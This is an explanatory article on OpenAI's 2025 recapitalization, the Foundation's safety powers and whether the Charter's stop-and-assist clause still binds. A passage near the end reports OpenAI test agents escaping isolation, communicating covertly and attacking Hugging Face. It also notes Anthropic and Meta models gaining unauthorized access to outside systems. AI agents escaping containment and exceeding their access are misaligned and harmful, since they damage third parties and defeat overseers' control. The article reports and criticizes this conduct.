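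The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court ordered it to reverse the decision. It gave way because OpenAI's staff could leave and a rich company was ready to employ them. The board's mistakes explain much of the anger, but a more careful board would have faced the same threat, perhaps from fewer people.

The episode offers little evidence about the cap, which nobody was trying to break. Its relevance to the clause depends on who would have opposed stepping aside. When the board dismissed Altman, it asked employees to accept a new boss. Under the clause, it would have asked them to give up their main project and probably most of the value of their units. But they would have had a published reason that they had agreed to in advance, and the leading project might have offered them jobs. If the chief executive had supported the decision, much of the resistance of November 2023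 might not have arisen. If the chief executive had opposed it, the board would have had to begin with another dismissal. In practice, the clause therefore needed management's support, although the 2019 structure gave management no right to block it.

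## How was the profit cap removed, and what replaced it?

OpenAI ended the profit cap on 28 October 2025, when it swapped investors' capped claims for ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps and received about a quarter of the company. It kept a veto over safety decisions and the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had first proposed to leave the nonprofit with much less.

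### Money with conditions

New investors pressed OpenAI to remove the cap. The 2019 contracts still bound earlier investors, but OpenAI needed more money, and the people offering it could set terms. The April 2025 open letter *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that investors had made recent funding contingent on the cap's removal.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. In March 2025 it agreed on a much larger round at $300 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Across the two rounds, investors could reportedly take back or withhold $26.6 billion if OpenAI didn't loosen the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Sherwood News reported that $20 billion of this was SoftBank's, with a deadline at the end of 2025. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and would have struggled without the money. The board was legally free to keep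 the cap, but it would have had to find another way to pay for the computers.

### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was reviewing the company's structure to serve the long-term success of the mission, make the nonprofit sustainable, and equip each arm to do its part. A public benefit corporation with ordinary shares would run the business. The nonprofit would own some of those shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. A blog post of the same title, *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission*, quotes the financial reason, which was to raise capital "with conventional terms like others in this space".

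OpenAI didn't mention the profit caps in this plan or say how many shares the nonprofit would get. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported a figure of about $30 billion for the nonprofit's stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) converts this into 19% of the company at its October valuation, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking.

The plan would give the nonprofit shares, and so wealth it could use much sooner than under the old terms. Those terms would have given it 2% of profits for years, and then perhaps an enormous residual or perhaps nothing. But Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a rich nonprofit busy with its own projects would leave the corporation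 free to become a "normal company".

*Not for Private Gain* went further, arguing that no sum of money could serve the charity's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance profit and purpose, and shareholders will usually want more profit. The letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to find out why safeguards that Altman had praised to the Senate in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had sent California a separate petition on 9 April. OpenAI's lawyers answered in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

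### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation, but the profit cap would still be removed. In a letter to employees, which Neowin's *OpenAI will not transition into a for-profit company* reproduces, Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies. He called the change "not a sale" but a move to something simpler, and pointed out that Anthropic and Musk's xAI were public benefit corporations too. Fortune reported that he also told reporters that demand for AI tools had been far higher than OpenAI expected, and that better access to capital would help with acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do".

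Removing the cap had the benefit of simplifying OpenAI's equity. Levine (2025) explained in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft were each entitled to different cash flows from future profits. Such units are hard to sell on a stock exchange or use to buy another company, because the price of each depends on its own cap.

Altman's point about rivals is harder to assess. If competition kept OpenAI's profits at an ordinary level, the cap would never limit investors' returns, but the investors who made their money conditional on removing it must have thought it could. His point works better as an argument about fundraising. An investor who disliked the cap could buy uncapped shares in a competitor, so the cap made it harder for OpenAI to raise money as the number of competitors grew. In 2023 OpenAI had defended the cap as protection against its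 own incentive to take risks for profit, but in 2025 it gave competition as its reason for removing the cap.

Critics were only partly satisfied. In a follow-up letter that month, Not for Private Gain warned that a controlling shareholder has much less power than the nonprofit had when it managed the business directly. The attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit, so they would also lose any power the nonprofit lost.

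### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published its first plan. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring within hours.

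The table condenses Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the result.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | The corporation | The corporation, under directors whom the nonprofit appoints |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
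| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The corporation, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

Neither official asked for a new limit on investors' returns. They concentrated on control, safety, and whether the nonprofit got a fair price. They also had OpenAI keep the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, as the corporation's guiding principles.

### Directors and a committee

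The nonprofit, now called the Foundation, controls the corporation through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and the power to remove them. The corporation also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can give them up.

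Shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation requires a two-thirds vote and lets other shareholders remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so if each share carries one vote, removing a director against its wishes would require the support of about 90% of the remaining shares. This protection will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

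The certificate also requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. On other matters, such as prices, lobbying or acquisitions, they have to balance the two. Some decisions that affect a race could belong to either category. Buying twice as many chips is a commercial decision, but it may also determine how soon a dangerous model exists. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", except to say that the term covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides.

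That committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the corporation is supposed to give the committee the right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the corporation's meetings as an observer. The other three members in October 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. A board document from September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

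Unlike the cap, this power can stop a release directly, whatever the release is worth to investors. The cap was meant to make investors less eager for a risky release in the first place. Now four part-time directors have to resist that eagerness each time it arises. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the first plan, told 80,000 Hours that relying on four volunteers without staff would be "a big failure mode".

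Except for Kolter, the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". Separate boards could disagree and slow each other down, but the Foundation's power to dismiss directors is a weak check if its board would be dismissing its own members. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards. It also requires that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board.

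The attorneys general can now sue over specific promises as well as general breaches of duty, and OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the state's consent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the corporation's mission. Whitmer thinks shareholders with at least 2% of the company could also sue if directors ignored the safety rule. That stake was worth $10 billion at the time, and few investors that large are likely to sue because OpenAI isn't cautious enough.

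### Microsoft's new terms

Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and those rights no longer end when AGI arrives. Whitmer called the change a "poignant loss" for the public.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were shorter, lasting until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first, as Fortune (2025) reported. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any OpenAI announcement that it had built AGI. Microsoft lost its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware and gave up its exclusive position as a cloud supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

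Microsoft's incentives changed considerably. Under the 2023 terms, it would have collected $92 billion by the time OpenAI had distributed about $180 billion, and nothing after that. Its 27% shareholding would give it only about $49 billion by the same point, but more than the old terms once total distributions pass about $341 billion. Microsoft and the other investors now gain from additional profit at any level. Of each dollar beyond the old caps, 74 cents now goes to private owners, who used to get none of it.

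The deal also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which could add a competitor to the race. Microsoft would have less reason than most competitors to fear losing to OpenAI, because it would own 27% of the company.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Suppose OpenAI eventually distributes a total of V to its owners, and the capped investors could claim at most C. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received V − C once those claims were paid. (It would also have received its 2% along the way, which is small enough to ignore here.) With shares it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

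V − C = 0.26V, or V = C / 0.74.

Claims under the 2023 terms came to $275 billion, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps for later investors, so the table uses a round $300 billion. The third column assumes OpenAI paid nothing for ten years while the caps rose by 20% a year, which would bring C to about $1.86 trillion.

| Total distributed | Nonprofit under fixed caps | Nonprofit after ten annual increases | Foundation with 26% |
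|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $0 | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $8.1 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI distributes less than about $405 billion, and worse above that. After ten increases in the caps, the break-even point is about $2.5 trillion. So the nonprofit is better off if OpenAI becomes a large and successful company, but worse off if AGI produces wealth on the scale the founders talked about.

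Those extreme futures can dominate the comparison even if they are unlikely. Suppose OpenAI will distribute either $200 billion or $10 trillion. With fixed caps, the nonprofit's old claim was worth more on average if the chance of the larger amount was above 0.7%. With ten years of increases in the caps, the threshold is only 0.9%. But if the $10 trillion came after twenty increases, investors would be entitled to all of it.

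OpenAI would object that V isn't the same in both cases, because a company without caps can raise more money and grow larger. That is surely true to some extent, but the growth would have to be very large to make up for the nonprofit's loss. If OpenAI would have distributed $1 trillion under fixed caps of $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion. Without caps, OpenAI would need to distribute about $2.7 trillion for the nonprofit's 26% to be worth as much.

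The Foundation's warrant could narrow the gap. A warrant is a right to acquire shares at a set price, and this one gives the Foundation "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year and, if OpenAI issued no new shares, a valuation of more than $5 trillion. OpenAI says the Foundation will get more shares the further the price exceeds the target, but it hasn't published the amounts. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion in 2040, and the old profit caps had risen over 15 years to a total of $4.6 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim would cover about 54% of the company's value. The warrant would then have to roughly double the Foundation's present share to close the gap.

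Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed, which could bias the safety committee. If only the share price at the end of the 15 years counts, as OpenAI describes it, the warrant would earn the Foundation nothing from a quick success that collapsed by 2040. The warrant still rewards risk-taking, because it pays nothing whether the final price is nine times higher or zero. This gives the Foundation, which can halt a release for safety reasons, an additional financial reason not to do so.

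### Was it a fair price?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. He said the nonprofit was selling the promise of AGI going well, which could be worth trillions, and "shouldn't sell it cheap". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also gives OpenAI's reply that the nonprofit's 26% stake didn't include the warrant. At a valuation of $500 billion, the gap between 26% and 50% was worth $120 billion.

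OpenAI also pointed out that its board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. The attorneys general had their own advisers, and California's agreement depends on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. But Bonta relied on information from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation without knowing the warrant's terms and the final caps. Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had given up, but thought this unlikely.

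OpenAI's chairman also made an argument about timing, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025). He announced that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", meaning protection against the harm that AI can do. Money that arrives only after AGI has made OpenAI immensely profitable can't pay for precautions before AGI. This is OpenAI's strongest argument for the exchange, and it depends on the Foundation spending the money soon.

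Whitmer thought the result was clearly better than the December plan, harder to call a great deal compared with the old structure, and "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". He credited public campaigners with giving the attorneys general the confidence to resist. Campaigning alone can't explain why the nonprofit's stake was worth more, since OpenAI's valuation also rose sharply during 2025. But the nonprofit's 26% share was also well above the percentage it had reportedly been offered in January.

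### The end of Musk's case

Musk wanted the courts to undo the restructuring. The day after the deal closed, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general couldn't "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Calling the deal hasty is unfair to Jennings, whose review had taken more than a year.

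At the trial in 2026, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. He asked the court to remove them and break up the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the nonprofit as much as $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, that his $38 million in donations came without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI.

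The jury deliberated for less than two hours. All nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and also dismissed the claims against Microsoft. The verdict left the restructuring in place for now, though Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals.

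### The first year

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the time of the verdict (Associated Press, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion. These figures suggest that the Foundation's stake had fallen to around 23%, probably because OpenAI had sold new shares.

The Foundation has been slow to spend. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of its wealth. Not For Private Gain notes that a private foundation would have to pay out 5%, or roughly $10 billion. The Foundation is a public charity, so that rule doesn't apply to it, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the Foundation will have spent very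 little of the $25 billion by then.

David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, joined both boards in July. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September, about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent director there. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* also lists deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders have invested. One is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the settlement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, who was a member of the safety committee, all had personal stakes in Cerebras.

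Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It listed three as potential violations: the rule that safety decisions be based only on the mission, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

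The safety committee seems to have used its power. Kolter testified in May that it had twice formally asked for a delay to a model release, that its requests for information had delayed other releases, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. OpenAI hasn't said which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

OpenAI faced a more serious test that summer, when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but decided that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It realized its own models were responsible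 only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

The committee's best-known power wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. Its general authority covers model development, but there is no public evidence that anyone told it about the earlier warning signs, or that it has staff who could have looked for them. *Not For Private Gain* doubts that a company considering only its mission would have handled the tests this way. Carelessness could explain the decisions as well as concern for profit, and outsiders can't tell which it was without the company's internal records. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

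OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the sale. California's agreement gives the state 21 days' notice of any amendment to the corporation's charter that would materially reduce those rights. But the Foundation's board would decide whether to approve the amendment, and most of its members also serve on the corporation's board.

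## Does the clause still apply, and has its condition been met?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn the stop-and-assist clause, and in October 2025 it agreed with two states to keep the Charter that contains it. But it left the clause out of the principles it published in April 2026, and a court would struggle to enforce it. By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were speaking openly about the arrival of AGI. If AGI is that close, several rivals could meet the Charter's two-year test. OpenAI's duty to stop competing would then depend on whether any of them is ahead and whether OpenAI considers that rival careful enough.

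### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

Until the restructuring closed, outsiders didn't know whether the clause would survive it. OpenAI didn't mention the clause in its December 2024 plan, and after the revised plan of May 2025, Not for Private Gain listed the clause's fate as "Unknown". The attorneys general then made the Charter a condition of the deal. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office told the Financial Times that this requirement was "one of the key concessions that we got", as Not for Private Gain noted in November 2025.

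In its summary of the interview with Tyler Whitmer, 80,000 Hours wrote that the clause "remains binding", but Whitmer himself was more careful. He thought it was a great sign that the attorneys general had included the Charter, but he would have liked some of it to be in the corporation's certificate of incorporation. In their written statement that month, he and his co-authors said that the clause wasn't in the certificate and would have to be there to bind the corporation legally.

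The provision is a single sentence in the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Under it, the public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The only action it clearly requires is publication, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company complies as long as the Charter stays on its website.

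California could answer that the same sentence describes how the corporation will behave, and that the state relied on such statements when it agreed not to object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice described the commitment in stronger terms. Its list of conditions includes the corporation "using the principles" in the Charter, so OpenAI would break the condition if it kept the Charter online but ignored it. But that wording leaves a lot of room for judgment. The clause is one sentence in a document that also requires OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, and OpenAI could say that it had weighed both.

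The Charter matters more because OpenAI's official mission contains so little about safety. Fortune (2026) quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, who warned that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable" for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor the corporation's explicitly refers to it. He slightly overstates the problem, since the nonprofit's 2020 certificate mentions efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AGI, though only as something the charity "may" support. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause is much more specific about what safety could require of OpenAI in a race.

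### Who could enforce or change it?

California can sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco, the venue the agreement names for disputes. Delaware's attorney general can also act on behalf of OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". A rival laboratory that wanted OpenAI's help would not be a party to either agreement.

A judge could easily order OpenAI to put the Charter back on its website. It would be much harder to order the company to stop competing with a rival and assist it, because the judge would have to find that the rival was careful and close to AGI, and then supply the terms that OpenAI left to "case-by-case agreements".

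The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions could be more useful than the promise about the Charter. Whether to keep racing against a careful rival that is about to build AGI is surely a safety question. If so, OpenAI's directors couldn't use shareholders' losses as a reason to keep racing. They would have to argue that humanity would be better off if OpenAI kept going, and an attorney general could cite the Charter against them. The Foundation's safety committee can halt releases, so it could carry out part of the promise to stop competing, but it has no evident power to make the company assist anyone.

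OpenAI could probably edit the Charter, or delete the clause from it, without asking anyone. The California agreement lists six kinds of change that need the nonprofit's written approval and four that require 21 days' notice to the state, such as moving either headquarters out of California. Changes to the OpenAI Charter are on neither list. (The agreement does protect the "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the corporation's certificate of incorporation.) Delaware must get advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which may or may not include changes to a statement of principles.

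The California agreement could cause a dispute because it requires OpenAI to publish the Charter "as published at" its web address but includes no copy of the text. OpenAI could argue that this means whatever appears at that address on a given day, while California could argue that it means the October 2025 text, since a promise to publish whatever OpenAI chooses would be worthless. California's reading makes more sense, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. But the wording of OpenAI's founding post has changed since 2015, and a similar edit to the Charter would reach a judge only if somebody noticed it and an attorney general decided to sue.

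### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It mentions neither the Charter nor any duty to stop for a rival. Some news outlets concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the pledge. Desmarais's Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, has a heading that begins "OpenAI will no longer step aside". The Kashmir Reader said OpenAI had "quietly dropped" the pledge.

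Both articles treated Altman's post as a new edition of the Charter, but the full text of the old Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June, two months later. In September, Not For Private Gain still cited the clause as part of the Charter, though it asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause. The clause was missing from the new principles, as the press reported, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI had repealed it.

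Altman's post comes closest to the clause under "resilience", where he says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the promise | "We commit" | "We expect" |
| When it applies | A careful rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems remain unsolved |
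| What OpenAI does | Stops competing and assists the rival | Collaborates with governments, agencies and other developers |
| What happens next | OpenAI has set no terms for resuming | OpenAI proceeds once the problems are "sufficiently solved" |
| Does it apply if OpenAI leads? | No | Yes |

The new sentence is weaker in most respects. It is a prediction about OpenAI's behavior, and OpenAI could collaborate with a rival on safety research while still trying to beat it. But the new sentence covers a case the clause leaves out, in which the leader makes the race safer by waiting until it has solved its safety problems. The Charter never required the leader to wait, and a company could sensibly hold both commitments.

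Altman also promised in the post that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the five principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI broke this promise in the same post, because Altman didn't say that the clause had been dropped or explain why. If they only added to the Charter, he had no repeal to announce, but he still didn't explain how the two documents fit together. He did explain another change of mind in the post, calling OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry" and describing what the company had learned from it.

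OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it relies mainly on the new list. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work and linked to Altman's post. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published weaker safety rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May while leaving its stricter Preparedness Framework in effect. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with California and European law, which is an ordinary reason for a second document. But in both cases, OpenAI kept an old promise in force while giving more prominence to a looser one.

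OpenAI also has a reason not to say that the new principles replaced the Charter, because that would contradict its agreements with California and Delaware. Confirming that the clause still applies would be awkward too, because people would ask which rivals meet its condition.

OpenAI could make a reasonable case for dropping the clause openly. On his personal blog that April, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring. His first principle, democratization, commits OpenAI to resisting the concentration of power. Giving OpenAI's staff and computers to the leading laboratory would leave fewer independent developers and make the leader more powerful. In 2018 the founders worried more about a rushed final stage of AGI development than about having too few competitors. Altman may now weigh those dangers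 differently, but he promised to explain changes like that.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026, a month before Altman's post, an argument circulated that OpenAI was already obliged to stop competing and assist Anthropic or Google. It relied on Altman's own forecasts that AGI would arrive within roughly the Charter's two-year window, and on public rankings that placed models from Anthropic and Google above OpenAI's. If AGI is less than two years away and rivals have the best models, the argument goes, a rival probably has a better-than-even chance of building it in that time.

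Whether a rival passes the Charter's example test depends more on how short the timelines are than on who is ahead. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of building AGI in each of the next two years if it hasn't already done so, or 75% over the whole period. A rival on the same path but six months behind has about a 65% chance over the same two years, and a rival a full year behind has 50%. Any competitor less than a year behind OpenAI would therefore pass the test. The test would no longer help identify one leading project, so OpenAI would have to rely on the rest of the clause, which requires that the rival come close to AGI "before we do" and be value-aligned and safety-conscious.

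The rankings are weak evidence of which developer is ahead. They compare only models that companies have chosen to release, usually by their scores on set tasks or by users' preferences between answers, whereas the Charter defines AGI by autonomous performance at most economically valuable work. A model could rank first because people like its writing, even if a competitor's unreleased model were much better at running a project for a month. Small leads can also disappear with the next release, and OpenAI could not practically switch to assisting a different laboratory every few weeks.

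Still, public rankings are some evidence when one company's models stay behind for a long time. OpenAI has better information, because it knows how its own unreleased models perform and can test its rivals' public ones. If it thought in March that it was closer to AGI than Anthropic or Google, it could have published a forecast with its reasons. The March argument gave OpenAI good reason to say how it would decide whether to stop, though it didn't prove that OpenAI had to.

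### Is OpenAI itself in front?

Six months later OpenAI looked much stronger. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, with large gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, had spoken openly of the arrival of AGI. On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had found a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

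In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. One was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis had been a widely used assumption about how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow with their size.

The clause doesn't require OpenAI to do anything if it is ahead, and it no longer applies at all if OpenAI has already built AGI, since no rival can then build it first. This is the simplest reply to the March argument, and the autumn results make it much more plausible than it was in the spring. But proving a hard theorem isn't evidence that a system can do most paid work, and the Charter's definition arguably includes physical jobs. Curi and colleagues also say Astra's supporters call it a "generational leap" toward AGI, which is a weaker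 claim than saying it is AGI. OpenAI would benefit from claiming to have built AGI, because it would help with investors and release the company from a duty to stop. Its rivals may have unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell who leads from OpenAI's announcements alone.

Commercial measures also don't settle whether the clause's condition has been met. Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation in April at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Investors pay for expected profits, which depend on customers and costs as well as on who will build AGI first.

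The order of events creates another difficulty. If Anthropic or Google came close to AGI in March and OpenAI overtook it by September, OpenAI could say that the duty had lapsed. But on one reading of the clause, OpenAI should have stopped in March, because the rival had come close first. If overtaking a rival cancels the duty, OpenAI has a reason to delay its decision and work faster in the meantime, which would produce the kind of race the clause was supposed to prevent.

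The hurried late-stage race that worried OpenAI in 2018 may already exist, whoever is ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Not For Private Gain gives an example of his concern. OpenAI had planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached "critical" capability, because the framework had no safeguards for such models. The company designated Astra as critical for cyberattacks before the update, so it had to work out the safeguards as it went. It first paused some of Astra's training and testing, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

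### Does any rival count as careful?

OpenAI could accept that a competitor is ahead and still refuse to help it, on the ground that the competitor isn't safety-conscious. If the competitor were Anthropic, OpenAI could quote people who have worked there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

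OpenAI could easily use these remarks to argue against yielding to Anthropic, but the argument would not be very good. The Charter requires a "safety-conscious" project, which is a lower standard than a safe company. If a rival had to solve alignment to qualify, then by Pachocki's account no laboratory would qualify, and the clause would have no practical effect. Coxon's criticism also applied to OpenAI, which had just announced its automated research intern while warning about systems that help build their successors.

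To justify refusing to stop, OpenAI would need to show that its rival is considerably less careful. Suppose the two are equally likely to win, and OpenAI's system would have an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's a 60% chance. The overall chance of a safe result is then 70%. If OpenAI stopped and the rival used the extra time to raise its chance to 70%, the overall chance would be the same. With the same 10-point improvement, refusing would make the world safer only if the gap between the companies were larger than 20 points. If both were at 70% and stopping raised the rival to 80%, OpenAI should stop, even though neither company is very safe.

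The 2026 record doesn't show a gap of that size in OpenAI's favor. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face the most serious of these incidents. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI has dissolved over about two years. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations that month until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Anthropic made the change after several failures of its own, so it is evidence of both carelessness and a willingness to respond.

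Google is harder to judge on this evidence. Herbst quotes Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, as saying that when he joined, the company allowed no external communication about the possibility of human extinction. Google could have taken the danger seriously without discussing it publicly, but such a rule would have made it harder for a competitor to tell how seriously.

The "value-aligned" condition gives OpenAI another way to refuse to assist a rival. Desmarais reports that in February Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, and OpenAI then signed a deal with the Department of War. Either company could cite this as proof that the other's values were wrong. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the race toward more powerful models on a deep schism between the two. Herbst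 similarly says the people in charge don't trust each other because "each thinks he’s the safe pair of hands". The clause's biggest practical weakness is that it lets OpenAI, which was founded partly out of distrust of a rival, decide which rivals are trustworthy.

### Outside pressure not to stop

Even if OpenAI decided that a rival qualified, saying so publicly would carry legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust waiver. The claims may fail, but OpenAI's lawyers now have a reason to discourage public talk of stopping for a competitor.

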